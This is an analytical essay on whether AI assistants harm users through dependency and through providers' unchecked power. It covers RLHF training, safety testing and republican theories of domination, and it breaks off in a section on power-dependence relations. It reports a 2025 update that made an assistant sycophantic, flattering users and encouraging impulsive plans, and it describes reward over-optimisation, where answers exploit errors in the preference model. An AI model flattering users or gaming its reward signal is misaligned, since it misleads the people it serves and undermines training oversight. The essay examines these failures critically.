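# Dependency and Domination as Harms of Optimised AI Assistance

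## How assistants are trained and what is usually counted as harm

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer system that answers questions, gives advice, keeps people company or does tasks for them, usually through conversation. Most worries about how these systems affect users concern bad answers, such as a false medical claim or encouragement to someone who is thinking of suicide. Dependency and domination can arise even when the answers are good. Dependency is reliance that has become hard to end because the person lacks good alternatives. Domination, a term from political philosophy, means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not anyone uses that power. People disagree about whether either counts as a harm when every answer was sound and the user is happy.

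The relationship involves a user, an assistant and a provider, which is the company or body that trains the assistant, runs it and can change it. Users often reach the assistant through another business that has built its own product on the provider's model. If that business can alter or withdraw the service, it shares the provider's position. After release, the provider still sets the limits within which users can direct the assistant, and it can change those limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions, in which some of OpenAI's rules bind the assistant whatever a developer or user asks, while others are defaults that developers and users can override.

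Suppose a shop owner starts using an assistant to write to her suppliers. The letters are clear and civil, they get late deliveries moving, and they take her two minutes instead of half an evening. After some months she asks it which of two wholesalers to use, then how much stock to order for Christmas, and eventually whether to renew the lease. The advice is good, and she would recommend the assistant to anyone. After two years, she can no longer write a difficult letter or plan a season's orders without it. The provider needs nobody's agreement to change how the assistant behaves, raise its price or shut it down.

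### How training works

A provider first trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This base model can continue a letter, but it has no settled tendency to do what a user wants. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and afterwards applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, the training system rates them, and each round of adjustment makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

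The ratings have to come from somewhere. People find it hard to write a perfect answer and much easier to say which of two answers is better, so providers collect comparisons. A rater might see two drafts of a letter about a late delivery and pick the second. From many such choices the provider trains a preference model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. In the usual formulation the scores have a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

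P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that A has an even chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead for A means that about 88 people in 100 should choose it. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The provider can now drop the human rater from the loop and optimise the assistant against the preference model, which never tires and costs little. The quantity to maximise is roughly the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that entered this stage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains the penalty as a guard against over-optimisation, where the assistant's score keeps rising because its answers exploit errors in the preference model and people would not in fact like them better. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name of the whole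 procedure.)

Written rules also enter training as examples to imitate and comparisons to learn from. Anthropic has a long document setting out the character and values it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this document to produce training material for later models, including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Claude, that human feedback still plays a central part in training, although training has moved well beyond human feedback alone.

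### Why a score is only a stand-in

Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the core problem the method addresses, and calls preference data a "proxy signal" for what people want. The rater who picked the second draft of the letter never learns whether the delivery arrived, or whether the person who sent the letter could write the next one unaided. She judges the text as she reads it. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets capture such short-term preferences, so optimising for them may not serve a user's long-term interests.

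The preferences used in training may also differ from those of a particular user. A statistical treatment that shares the book's main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the preference data as noisy and potentially heterogeneous, and the procedure as inferring one underlying measure of quality from that data. A busy manager and an apprentice who wants to learn the trade may make the same request for a letter but want different kinds of help. If most raters judge as the manager would, the assistant will help the apprentice in the way that suits the manager.

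In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in the company's standard tests but made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, users in a small trial liked the new version. A few expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good test and trial results.

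That fault was obvious, and the company noticed it within days. The shop owner's loss of practice would not draw attention in the same way, since neither she nor anyone else would notice a particular day on which it happened.

Providers know about the problem. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate desires from her long-term flourishing and warn that technology can easily serve the first at the expense of the second. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as that of someone who wants a piece of code and has no wish to learn to write it. OpenAI likewise says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does her no good. These are aims, and Anthropic itself tells readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality. One reason for the gap may be that models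 learn a rule about a user's long-term good largely from examples and rankings of responses, in which long-term effects on her are hard to see.

### What providers test for

Providers test assistants extensively for harm before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, reports tests with harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model avoided facilitating the harm in 94.67% of its responses without added instructions, and in 99.53% with the standing instructions it receives in Anthropic's own app. The grading was strict. Much of the shortfall came from responses like one in which the model refused to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Other tests cover child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias, elections and false statements of fact.

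OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its main safety measure is a "safe completion rate", the share of cases, in difficult conversations modelled on real use, where the model's response and actions stayed within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI picks up complaints separately, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in trials with users. The shop owner is a satisfied customer, and her approval and daily return would show up that way in these figures.

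Most of these tests cover one answer, or at most one conversation, partly because training rates responses and partly because longer-term effects are hard to grade. A grader can tell from the text whether it contains instructions for a weapon, but not whether it left the reader less capable, which may not show for years. OpenAI made five major updates to one model in about a year, so a two-year trial of any version would have ended after that version was replaced. Privacy restrictions also meant that Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts and could not follow a person from one conversation to the next.

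Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show how much it can matter whether a test covers a single answer or a whole conversation. On single requests, the bare model, without the app's standing instructions, gave harmless responses 99.30% of the time. In whole conversations, where another model played a user following a script designed by experts, the bare model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%, with a wide margin of error. Adding the app's standing instructions raised that to 94%. The drop between the two kinds of test suggests that single-answer tests miss something, but it is not a reliable measure of how much, because the tests use different standards and the conversations are deliberately hard.

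Providers have begun to broaden what they check for. OpenAI notes that in conversations about self-harm and violence, often no single message reveals the danger, and it has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In October 2025 it also introduced an evaluation for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and its policy for GPT-6 Astra is that the assistant should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. But graders apply these standards to what the assistant writes. They would fail a response that presents the assistant as a replacement for someone's friends. If the assistant wrote excellent letters to a user's suppliers for two years, they would pass every letter, even if the user had come to depend on it to write them.

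### Harm as being worse off

In everyday talk, something usually counts as harming a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the size of the harm is the size of the difference. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) illustrates it with an automated car that drives into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob. On this account, the car did not harm Bob, because he would have suffered worse injuries had it done nothing.

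*Counterfactual harm* (2022), a paper that builds on the comparative account, contrasts that account with the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's non-comparative view, on which to harm someone is to cause a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, disease, disability or death. The shop owner has suffered none of these. Another alternative leaves out causes and considers only whether an event made the person's situation worse. *Counterfactual harm* objects that this would not distinguish losses caused by an assistant from losses due to a fluctuating market.

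The comparative account suits the providers' tests because they can apply it to one answer at a time. For each letter, the test is whether she is better off with it than without it. In the first month, the alternative was a decent letter she would have written herself. By the twentieth month, she is out of practice and would write a worse one. The measured benefit of each letter therefore grows as her ability shrinks, even if the assistant's letters never improve. Each comparison is correct on its own terms, but its baseline already includes any effect the earlier letters had on her.

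One can instead compare the two years as a whole with an alternative, but then one has to specify which alternative. Without any assistant, she would have kept her skill, lost many evenings, and perhaps run the shop less well. With an assistant that explained its suggestions, she might have had most of the benefit and kept more of the skill. If she had turned this provider down, she might well have signed up with a competitor and fared the same. In that case, on a strict comparison, the first provider did her no harm, and by the same reasoning neither would the competitor have. The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* can give a different answer from the comparative account in cases like this, where a different act would not have changed how the person fared.

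### What she has lost and what others can do

The shop owner has lost her ability to write letters, and with it perhaps the habit of making up her own mind about the business. It is unclear whether this is bad for her. People often give up skills in exchange for something better, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat lost skill as disempowering in itself. On their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. They make an exception for skills that a person needs in order to see her situation accurately or act on her own values. Letter-writing is probably not one of these skills, but it is harder to say whether deciding what kind of shop to run is one.

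A user who depends on an assistant is also subject to the decisions of the company that runs it. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to ChatGPT users over two days without announcing it in advance, and withdrew it in about a day once it saw the problem. The release was a mistake and the withdrawal corrected it, but the company used the same power in both, and users had no formal say in either. Companies also use this power when they retire a model. Askell and Carlsmith record Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its retired models (the numbers that make up the trained network) for as long as the company exists, but this does not give customers a right to keep using a model they have built their working day around.

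Dependency and domination can each exist without the other. Suppose the same assistant ran on a computer in the back of the shop, in a version that nobody could alter or switch off remotely. Her skill would still fade, but no provider would have power over her. Or suppose she wrote every letter and made every decision herself, but kept her accounts and supplier records in a provider's system and could not get them out. Her abilities would be intact, but the provider could still do her a great deal of damage. The remedies therefore differ. She would need practice to restore her skill and a better contract to limit the provider's power. In the original story, though, each problem makes the other worse. In the first month she could have responded to a price rise by going back to writing her own letters, but after two years she may have to pay it.

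## Domination as power that need not be used

Suppose the provider never raises the shop owner's price. It keeps the assistant running, doesn't tamper with its advice and warns her of every small change. On a common view of freedom, she has lost no freedom, because nobody has stopped her from doing anything. But philosophers in the republican tradition, which began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party, think the provider's power makes her less free even if the provider never uses it.

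The standard republican example is a slave with a kind master. Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) reports that the Romans called this relationship *dominatio* and thought it made the slave unfree however well the master behaved. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who studies his master's moods to stay on his good side, and so suffers less interference over time. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, this slave would be growing freer, which seems wrong, since he is only getting better at pleasing his owner.

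Pettit explains the rival views of freedom by picturing a choice as a set of doors. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is free if the door she pushes on opens. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by coming to enjoy prison, so he required every door to be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit agrees but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will.

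### The parts of the definition

In Pettit's best-known definition, from the 1990s, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other.

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a draft for a seminar at New York University, defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a cost), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The shop owner's provider could double its fee, which would replace a cheap letter with an expensive one. It could train the assistant to favour one of her two wholesalers without telling her, which would misrepresent her options. It could also shut the service down, but that is less clearly interference, because it may only be ceasing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018)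 reports a similar worry from Tom O'Shea about medical care, where someone who has trouble getting about may be at the mercy of people who merely fail to provide transport. Closing the service looks more like interference once the shop owner has lost her other ways of planning a season's orders, because it would then leave her unable to do something she could do before she signed up.

On Pettit's view, a party has the power to interfere only if it knows that it can. If nobody at the company realised that the assistant could steer users towards one wholesaler, the company would have the means to interfere in that way but not yet the power. The shop owner does not need to know about the company's power to be made less free by it. Someone who learns only afterwards that another person could have interfered with her was still less than fully free at the time.

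Republicans such as Pettit call a power to interfere "arbitrary" when nothing checks it, whatever its holder does with it. The word is misleading, because such power need not be random, wicked or unreasonable. A slave who can predict his master perfectly is no freer for it. Pettit now prefers the term "uncontrolled".

Pettit concentrates on the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their own society, such as managing their affairs, speaking, moving house, getting hold of resources and making contracts. Uncontrolled power over choices like these amounts to domination of the person, which is more serious than domination of a single choice. The list of basic liberties changes with technology and culture. Using this particular assistant is surely not a basic liberty, but running her own business probably is, and the provider has power over that liberty to the extent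 that she can no longer run the business without the assistant.

Domination also comes in degrees. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit names five things that can vary: how agreeable the powerful party finds interfering, whether its ability to interfere is momentary or lasting, whether it ever uses that ability, what kind of interference it can carry out, and how difficult or dangerous interfering would be. The provider can interfere for as long as the service lasts, and in the story it need only decide to do so. The main obstacles are bad publicity and the loss of customers.

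### Why goodwill is not enough

Republicans hold that freedom must survive a change in the powerful party's wishes, which philosophers call the robustness requirement. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) describes a test for this, taken from Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism. The test is to suppose that the powerful party wants to interfere, while everything else stays the same, including the laws and what everyone else wants. If interference would follow, the party already has the power to interfere. In the shop owner's case, new owners who care only about revenue might buy the provider. If they could double her fee the next morning, the previous owners could have done so too.

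A check on power reduces domination only if it comes from outside the powerful party or disables that party as a phobia would. "Freedom requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others," Pettit wrote in a 2012 book that Simpson quotes. Moral conviction is not enough either, because its holder could abandon it or act against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to serve their users' long-term good. On this view, those statements leave the companies' power unchanged, even if they are sincere. They would begin to reduce domination if outsiders could hold the companies to them.

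This is a strict view, and Pettit may not keep to it. His list of things that vary includes how agreeable the powerful party finds interfering, which seems to make character relevant again. He could say that reluctance matters only when it is strong enough to be a kind of inability, but then it would rarely matter.

Republicans therefore want to reduce the master's domination of others, and do not much care about making him a better master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists curbing his power and reducing other people's dependence on him as two ways to do this. For the shop owner, that means either constraining the provider or making it easy for her to leave. Some critics reply that this is an obscure way of talking about the probability of interference.

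No law can protect everyone against every possible interference, so Pettit sets a threshold, which he calls the eyeball test. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Because the test depends on reasons rather than feelings, a servant whose employer could ruin him fails it even if he is defiant, and a timid person who cringes before harmless neighbours passes. In the 2026 draft, Pettit adds that trivial penalties do not matter, and that social pressure sometimes restrains the powerful well enough without the law.

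Pettit's eyeball test fits the shop owner's case only loosely, because she cannot look a company in the eye. A slave can gain something by flattering his master, but she has nothing to gain by flattering a provider that charges millions of customers the same price and has never heard of her. But if the provider can close an individual account without giving a reason, she would have to think twice before disputing a bill or criticising the company in public, which is the sort of deference Pettit has in mind.

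### What would bring the power under control

Republicans accept that some powers to interfere do not dominate anyone, but they disagree about what makes a power dominating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit held in his early work that power is not arbitrary if it has to track the interests of the people subject to it. He meant the interests they avow or would readily avow, not what an expert thinks would be good for them.

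Pettit later put the point in terms of control. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with a day's notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her the key, he interferes with her choice, but on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. He would dominate her if he kept the key out of spite, or because he had decided for himself that she drank too much. Citizens cannot each instruct the state in this way, so Pettit asks that they have an equal share in controlling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the move to "control" as a clearer wording of the same view. The political theorists Samuel Arnold and John Harris think the early view was different and better.

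Frank Lovett, in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, departs from the main republican view. He thinks that power does not dominate to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. The people subject to the power need not have written the rules or even benefit from them. In his example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ruling group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The group keeps its privileges, but its members can no longer do whatever they like.

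The three accounts differ on whether the provider dominates the shop owner, depending on what constrains the provider. It might be constrained only by its own good intentions. It might write a contract that lets it double the price at ninety days' notice but forbids secret favours to wholesalers, with courts enforcing every clause. Or its users might elect its board, with one vote each, and the board might be free to change anything at any meeting.

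| What binds the provider | Power must track users' avowed interests | Users must control the power | Known and enforced rules must bind the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own good intentions | Dominates | Dominates | Dominates |
| A contract it wrote itself | Dominates wherever the terms let it act against her interests | Dominates, because users had no say in the terms | Does not dominate within the terms |
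| A board that users elect | Does not dominate if elections make the board heed what she wants | Does not dominate if her equal share gives her real control | Dominates, because no rule binds the board |

On every account, good intentions fail to remove domination. The accounts differ most over the contract. With it, the shop owner knows what to expect, and ninety days might be long enough to find another service or get back into practice. But she still cannot stop the increase, and the party that benefits from it wrote the clause. In his early work, Lovett accepted a similarly uncomfortable consequence, that apartheid might cease to be domination if its officials kept strictly to explicit rules, although it would still be oppressive. In later work he counts any public constraint as reducing domination to some extent, which seems to describe the contract's effect on her better.

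An elected board would give the shop owner one vote among millions, and Simpson doubts that anyone controls a decision through so small a share, even when all the shares are equal. Pettit, writing about the state, answers that people must also be able to contest and resist decisions. Without that ability, an equal vote would give the shop owner very little control if most users wanted something else.

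The interest-tracking account has a particular difficulty with assistants, although it looks the most generous to users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if people's interests are whatever they say they are, the account cannot detect domination in people whose views someone else has thoroughly shaped. The shop owner takes advice from the assistant every day, and some of what she says she wants may have come from it. Competition alone, without rules or votes, may not make the provider track her interests, because it works best for customers who have not yet chosen a provider or can easily leave. After two years, she has chosen one and cannot easily leave.

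### Whether domination is everywhere

If domination is only a capacity, it seems to exist wherever one person is stronger or cleverer than another. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower any of his neighbours but never will. Marilyn Friedman, a feminist critic of Pettit, mentions people persuasive enough to talk the gullible out of their savings. Domination this common would hardly be worth complaining about. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

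Friedman's remedy is to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. The giant would then not dominate his neighbours, but, as Victoria Costa has objected, neither would a husband whose wife avoids trouble only by coaxing him and keeping out of his way. A less drastic remedy is to count only interference that people could carry out without serious risk of punishment. The giant lives under laws against assault, so his neighbours do not have to rely on his good nature. The kindly master faced no such laws. In the story, nothing penalises the provider for raising its price, so in that respect it is closer to the master than to the giant.

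Groups raise a harder problem. Keith Dowding has argued that for any person, some collection of other people could stop her from doing something if they acted together. A professor's students, for example, could drive him from the classroom. Pettit and Christian List replied that students who merely share a room are not an organised group and have no plan to act on.

Simpson thinks that this reply fails, and that republican freedom is therefore impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together but none alone. Suppose one master wants to attack and the other two are benevolent. The slave depends on the goodwill of those two, and would be wise to stay on good terms with them. If the hostile master becomes benevolent too, the slave is safer, but only because of that master's new goodwill, and Pettit has said that other people's goodwill cannot make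 anyone free. Everyone who lives among other people is in this slave's position, including presidents and generals. Pettit cannot reply that a loose collection of people has no power until it organises, because he relies on such a collection, the citizens, to keep the government in check.

Lovett answers by separating people who might band together from those who already know that they would. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, the diners have made no agreement, but each can expect the others and the staff to help remove him. Lovett calls such a group a latent team. Students in an ordinary classroom have no such expectation, so the professor can reasonably ignore the possibility that they will band together against him. This distinction explains the two cases well, but it makes a person's freedom depend partly on what the people around her expect of one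 another, which can change quickly.

The provider is a single company whose managers can already make decisions together, so its power over the shop owner does not depend on strangers joining forces against her.

### Carers, parents and unequal standing

Carers have a lot of power over the people they look after. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Friedman and the philosopher Eva Kittay think that republicans make such relationships look suspect when nothing is wrong with them, and Pettit once accepted that, in a world without law, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do. For Kittay, unequal power becomes domination only when someone abuses it. On her view, a provider whose assistant wrote the shop owner only good letters would not be dominating the owner.

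The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a relationship can be good as a whole without being good in every part. To refute the republican, one would have to show that family life would be worse if parents had less unchecked power and everything else stayed the same. The history of children's rights suggests otherwise, since laws against abuse reduced parents' power without making them love their children less. At some point further limits might destroy family life, and republicans would then have to admit that non-domination is one good among several and can be outweighed by the others.

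That reply applies to assistants too. The help may be valuable and the provider's unchecked power over it still regrettable, if that power can be limited without making the help worse. This will not always be possible. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in about a day, but the flattery would have lasted much longer if every user had to consent to every change.

Dorothea Gädeke, another political philosopher, thinks domination rests on laws and customs that give one kind of person a lower standing than another, rather than on a capacity to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he has uncontrolled power over his victim, which Gädeke calls an opportunistic capacity. But the law still treats him as property, and it would be strange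 to call him the one who dominates. On this view, the gentle giant does not dominate either, because he is strong but has no superior standing.

Pettit agrees that a lasting inequality of power matters more than a passing opportunity, but he still thinks a mugger dominates his victim during the mugging. In his view, structures such as poverty and racist norms matter because they expose people to domination by particular individuals and companies, though other philosophers think such structures can dominate people directly. Andreas Schmidt's example of two evenly matched gunslingers lends Pettit some support. Neither has higher standing, but each is at the mercy of the other, who could draw first. Callum Zavos MacRae, who defends the status view, says the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will but that this is not domination, so the dispute is partly about what "domination" means.

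The choice between Gädeke's and Pettit's accounts would affect how one judged the provider. On Gädeke's account, the judgement would depend on whether law and custom give users a lower standing, for instance by letting the provider rewrite the terms while users can only accept them or leave. Pettit's account considers only what the provider could do to the shop owner and what would stop it.

### Kolodny's challenge and Pettit's answer

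Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) challenges the republican idea as a whole. According to Pettit's 2026 draft, Kolodny thinks republicans chose the right examples, such as slavery and caste, but misdescribed what is wrong with them. For Kolodny, the complaint against having a master is that one ranks below another human being. He calls this subordination, and thinks it explains our objections better than exposure to someone's will does.

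Pettit distinguishes subordination from domination. One person can be another's inferior by being under his power, but also by having less power over third parties or by receiving less respect for no good reason. Subordination also depends on what the people involved do or think. In an example of Kolodny's, Hyman has power over Loman, but Loman becomes his inferior only if Hyman uses the power or endorses having it, or if Loman submits to it. Fearing Hyman would count as submission, and so would being grateful for his restraint. Domination requires none of these conditions. Pettit and Kolodny also disagree about when a complaint is serious. For Pettit, it is serious when power threatens someone's basic liberties, while for Kolodny it is serious when inequality is "untempered", which means roughly that it is neither brief, nor limited in scope, nor easy to escape.

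Pettit also answers Kolodny's charge of "possibilism", which is that republicans worry about how someone might treat you in "some counterfactual world" when they should attend to what happens in this one. Pettit replies that "possible" covers two situations. It may be possible *for* an existing person or company to interfere with you now, or possible *that* someone will one day acquire the ability. An ability that someone already has is a fact about this world even if it is never used, just as a glass is brittle even if nobody ever drops it. In both situations you should worry more as interference becomes more likely, but an existing power gives you a further reason for complaint, which remains however unlikely its use.

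Pettit uses the same distinction to answer Kolodny's claim that domination would be inescapable. Kolodny argues that if any will can dominate you, so can the will that other people would have if they united against you, and there is always some group that could unite. Pettit answers that this group has not yet formed. People have joint power over you only when each knows that the others would back him, as the customers might in a café full of hostile racists. By this reasoning, Simpson's slave would be free of his three benevolent masters unless each master knew that he could count on another.

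Pettit then turns to what each ideal would require of the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the law and customs of the time. Pettit argues that if subordination were Nora's only problem, Torvald's complete goodwill towards her would be enough to solve it, whereas ending domination would take a change in the law. He adds that Kolodny's view makes it partly Nora's job to stop submitting, and so leaves room to blame her if she does not. But as Pettit lists Kolodny's conditions, any one of them is sufficient for subordination, and gratitude for restraint counts as submission. Torvald's goodwill would therefore not end the subordination if Nora felt lucky to have it.

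Pettit also overstates what law can do when he calls it both necessary and sufficient for protecting citizens from one another's domination. Two years earlier he had written, more plausibly, that law would not suffice on its own, because people can dominate one another through gossip, bullying and mockery, which no law can usefully contain.

The final part of the draft concerns the state, which protects citizens from one another but could easily dominate them itself. Pettit distinguishes three powers it might have: to keep people inside its borders, to single some of them out, and to impose whatever laws it likes on everyone. A constitution can guarantee the right to leave. General laws and independent courts can prevent officials from singling out individuals. Elections can limit the choice of laws, as can challenges in the courts, the media and the streets. These checks are good enough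 when people who lose out from a decision, such as neighbours of a new prison, have good reason to see it as tough luck and not as the work of a hostile will.

Kolodny, drawing on Simpson, objects that a people strong enough to check the state would be strong enough to dominate any single citizen. Pettit answers that citizens acting together are like a crew of lifeguards, who can only carry out whichever of their drills fits the situation, and unlike a town council, which can form new plans for whatever comes up. Citizens have established ways to vote, sue and protest, but none for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but that does not enable them to attack cyclists together. Kolodny suggests that the people could stop checking the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit replies that a shared plan for checking the state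 does not give people a shared plan for ceasing to check it.

This is the weakest part of the draft. Simpson had already described holidaymakers who form a chain to pull a swimmer out of the sea. They have not rehearsed this, but it seems true, before anyone links arms, that together they can save him. Presumably, people could improvise an attack in the same way. Pettit even allows that citizens might use their democratic procedures to go outside the constitution, though he calls this a power they might come to have, not one they already have.

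This defence does not help a company that runs an assistant, because the company is like the council, not the lifeguards. Its managers can decide tomorrow to do something that none of them has thought of today. It may also have powers roughly like the state's three. It could make it impossible for the shop owner to take her records elsewhere, close only her account, or rewrite the terms for everyone. Pettit can call each of these domination by the company. Kolodny cannot say that the company ranks above her, because he thinks ranking a person against a collective body is a category mistake. He would have to direct the complaint at the people who run the company, as he does with the state. But he thinks subordination requires a genuine relationship between individuals, and the shop owner and the chief executive have never dealt with each other. Even if they had, Kolodny thinks inequality matters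 less when a person can readily escape it, so the strength of her complaint would depend on how hard it would be for her to leave.

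## When using a system becomes depending on it

The shop owner uses her AI assistant every day, but daily use alone does not make it hard to give up. She also uses the same pen every day and could replace it in five minutes. People often call any heavy use of AI "dependence", which groups together several conditions with different causes and remedies.

Reliance is using a system for a task, whether or not one has other ways to do it. In her first month, the shop owner relied on the assistant for letters she could still write herself. Overreliance is trusting a system beyond its competence, as she would if she ordered her Christmas stock based on a forecast the assistant made without her sales figures. Dependency is reliance that has become hard to end, as hers has after two years. Deskilling is losing an ability by leaving the work to a machine. When she tries to write a difficult letter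 now, it comes out worse than it used to.

Emotional attachment is caring about a particular assistant for its own sake. Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and the provider replaces it with another that is just as kind and well informed. If he is attached, he will feel that he has lost someone. The shop owner would hardly notice the swap as long as the letters stayed good. Addiction is compulsive use that the person struggles to control and continues despite harm. One example is a student who chats until four every morning, misses exams because of it and has tried several times to stop.

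Improving an assistant can reduce overreliance and increase dependency at the same time. If the forecasts became accurate, the shop owner's trust in them would no longer be excessive, even if she never checked one. But she would also lose more if she stopped using them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported failures, cites earlier research on a related problem: the person who must eventually take over from an automated system is less prepared the better the system performs. In some of the failures studied, people had stopped supervising properly while the system was still performing as expected.

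Dependency can occur without deskilling. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), Green reserves the word "dependency" for cases where AI does something no human could do, such as processing enormous amounts of data. People in these cases need the machine to do the job, but they haven't lost a skill. Green's usage is too narrow to cover the shop owner, who once did the work herself.

### How engineers and young adults draw the lines

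Researchers asked users about these conditions in two 2026 studies. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries. They define dependence as routine use of a tool because it is useful, which people can usually reverse by choice. This is close to the meaning of reliance in this section's first example. They define overreliance as excessive trust and addiction as compulsive use, as is ordinary for both terms.

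The researchers asked people to imagine arriving at work to find the AI tools gone. Forty-five said they would work more slowly or with more effort, and 35 said it would make little or no difference. One of the 35 would switch to Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Nineteen gave answers that the researchers classed as overreliance, including one person who would wait until the tool came back. The question is a rough test of exit cost, which is what a person loses by giving up a system for her best alternative. The exit cost seems to have been modest for most of those who gave a clear answer.

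The evidence on overreliance is harder to interpret. Most of the engineers would not put AI-written code into a live product without human review, but about half often turned to AI before checking documentation or asking colleagues. The researchers count this preference as a sign of overreliance, but by their own definition it is one only if the engineers trust the AI more than it deserves. For many questions, the AI may be the best source available.

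The engineers' answers about addiction conflicted. More than half chose "often" or "very often" for most of the ten questions about it, such as whether they felt restless without the tools. Yet their written comments rarely mentioned compulsion or loss of control, and de Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that the habit is mostly practical. That is plausible, since someone who isn't addicted will also spend longer with a tool than she intended when fixing a difficult bug. But people asked to describe a working day without AI may not volunteer that they have tried to cut down and failed.

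In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) let 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all of whom used chatbots at least once a week, say what dependence meant to them. Respondents associated it with turning to the chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save effort, and delegating their own learning, decisions or emotional life to it. Milton and colleagues separate saving effort from delegation. A programmer who now reviews code instead of writing it has changed roles to save time, while someone who feels unable to decide anything before consulting a chatbot has delegated part of her thinking. Respondents also described their abilities weakening. One felt almost helpless facing a new problem without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn to solve it.

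Of the 290, 74 agreed that they were dependent. They typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but session length did not distinguish the groups. On average, the 74 disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires meant to detect AI dependence. Their median answer to a statement that they could not bear to lose access was the strongest possible disagreement. The researchers conclude that such questionnaires, many of them modelled on addiction, miss what young people mean by dependence. Some of the 74 may have been describing frequent use that made them uneasy but that they could have stopped without much trouble. Asking them the engineers' question about a day without AI would have helped to distinguish such use from dependence.

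### Dependence and power

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of how one party's dependence gives another party power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that power belongs to a relationship and is not a trait of a person, since someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. His central claim is an equation:

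Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B has invested in goals that A helps her reach, and falls with how easily she can reach them elsewhere. Someone building a house depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders would give him a loan. What B would have to give up to use the alternatives also counts. Emerson specifies only the direction of these effects and treats how exactly they combine as an empirical question.

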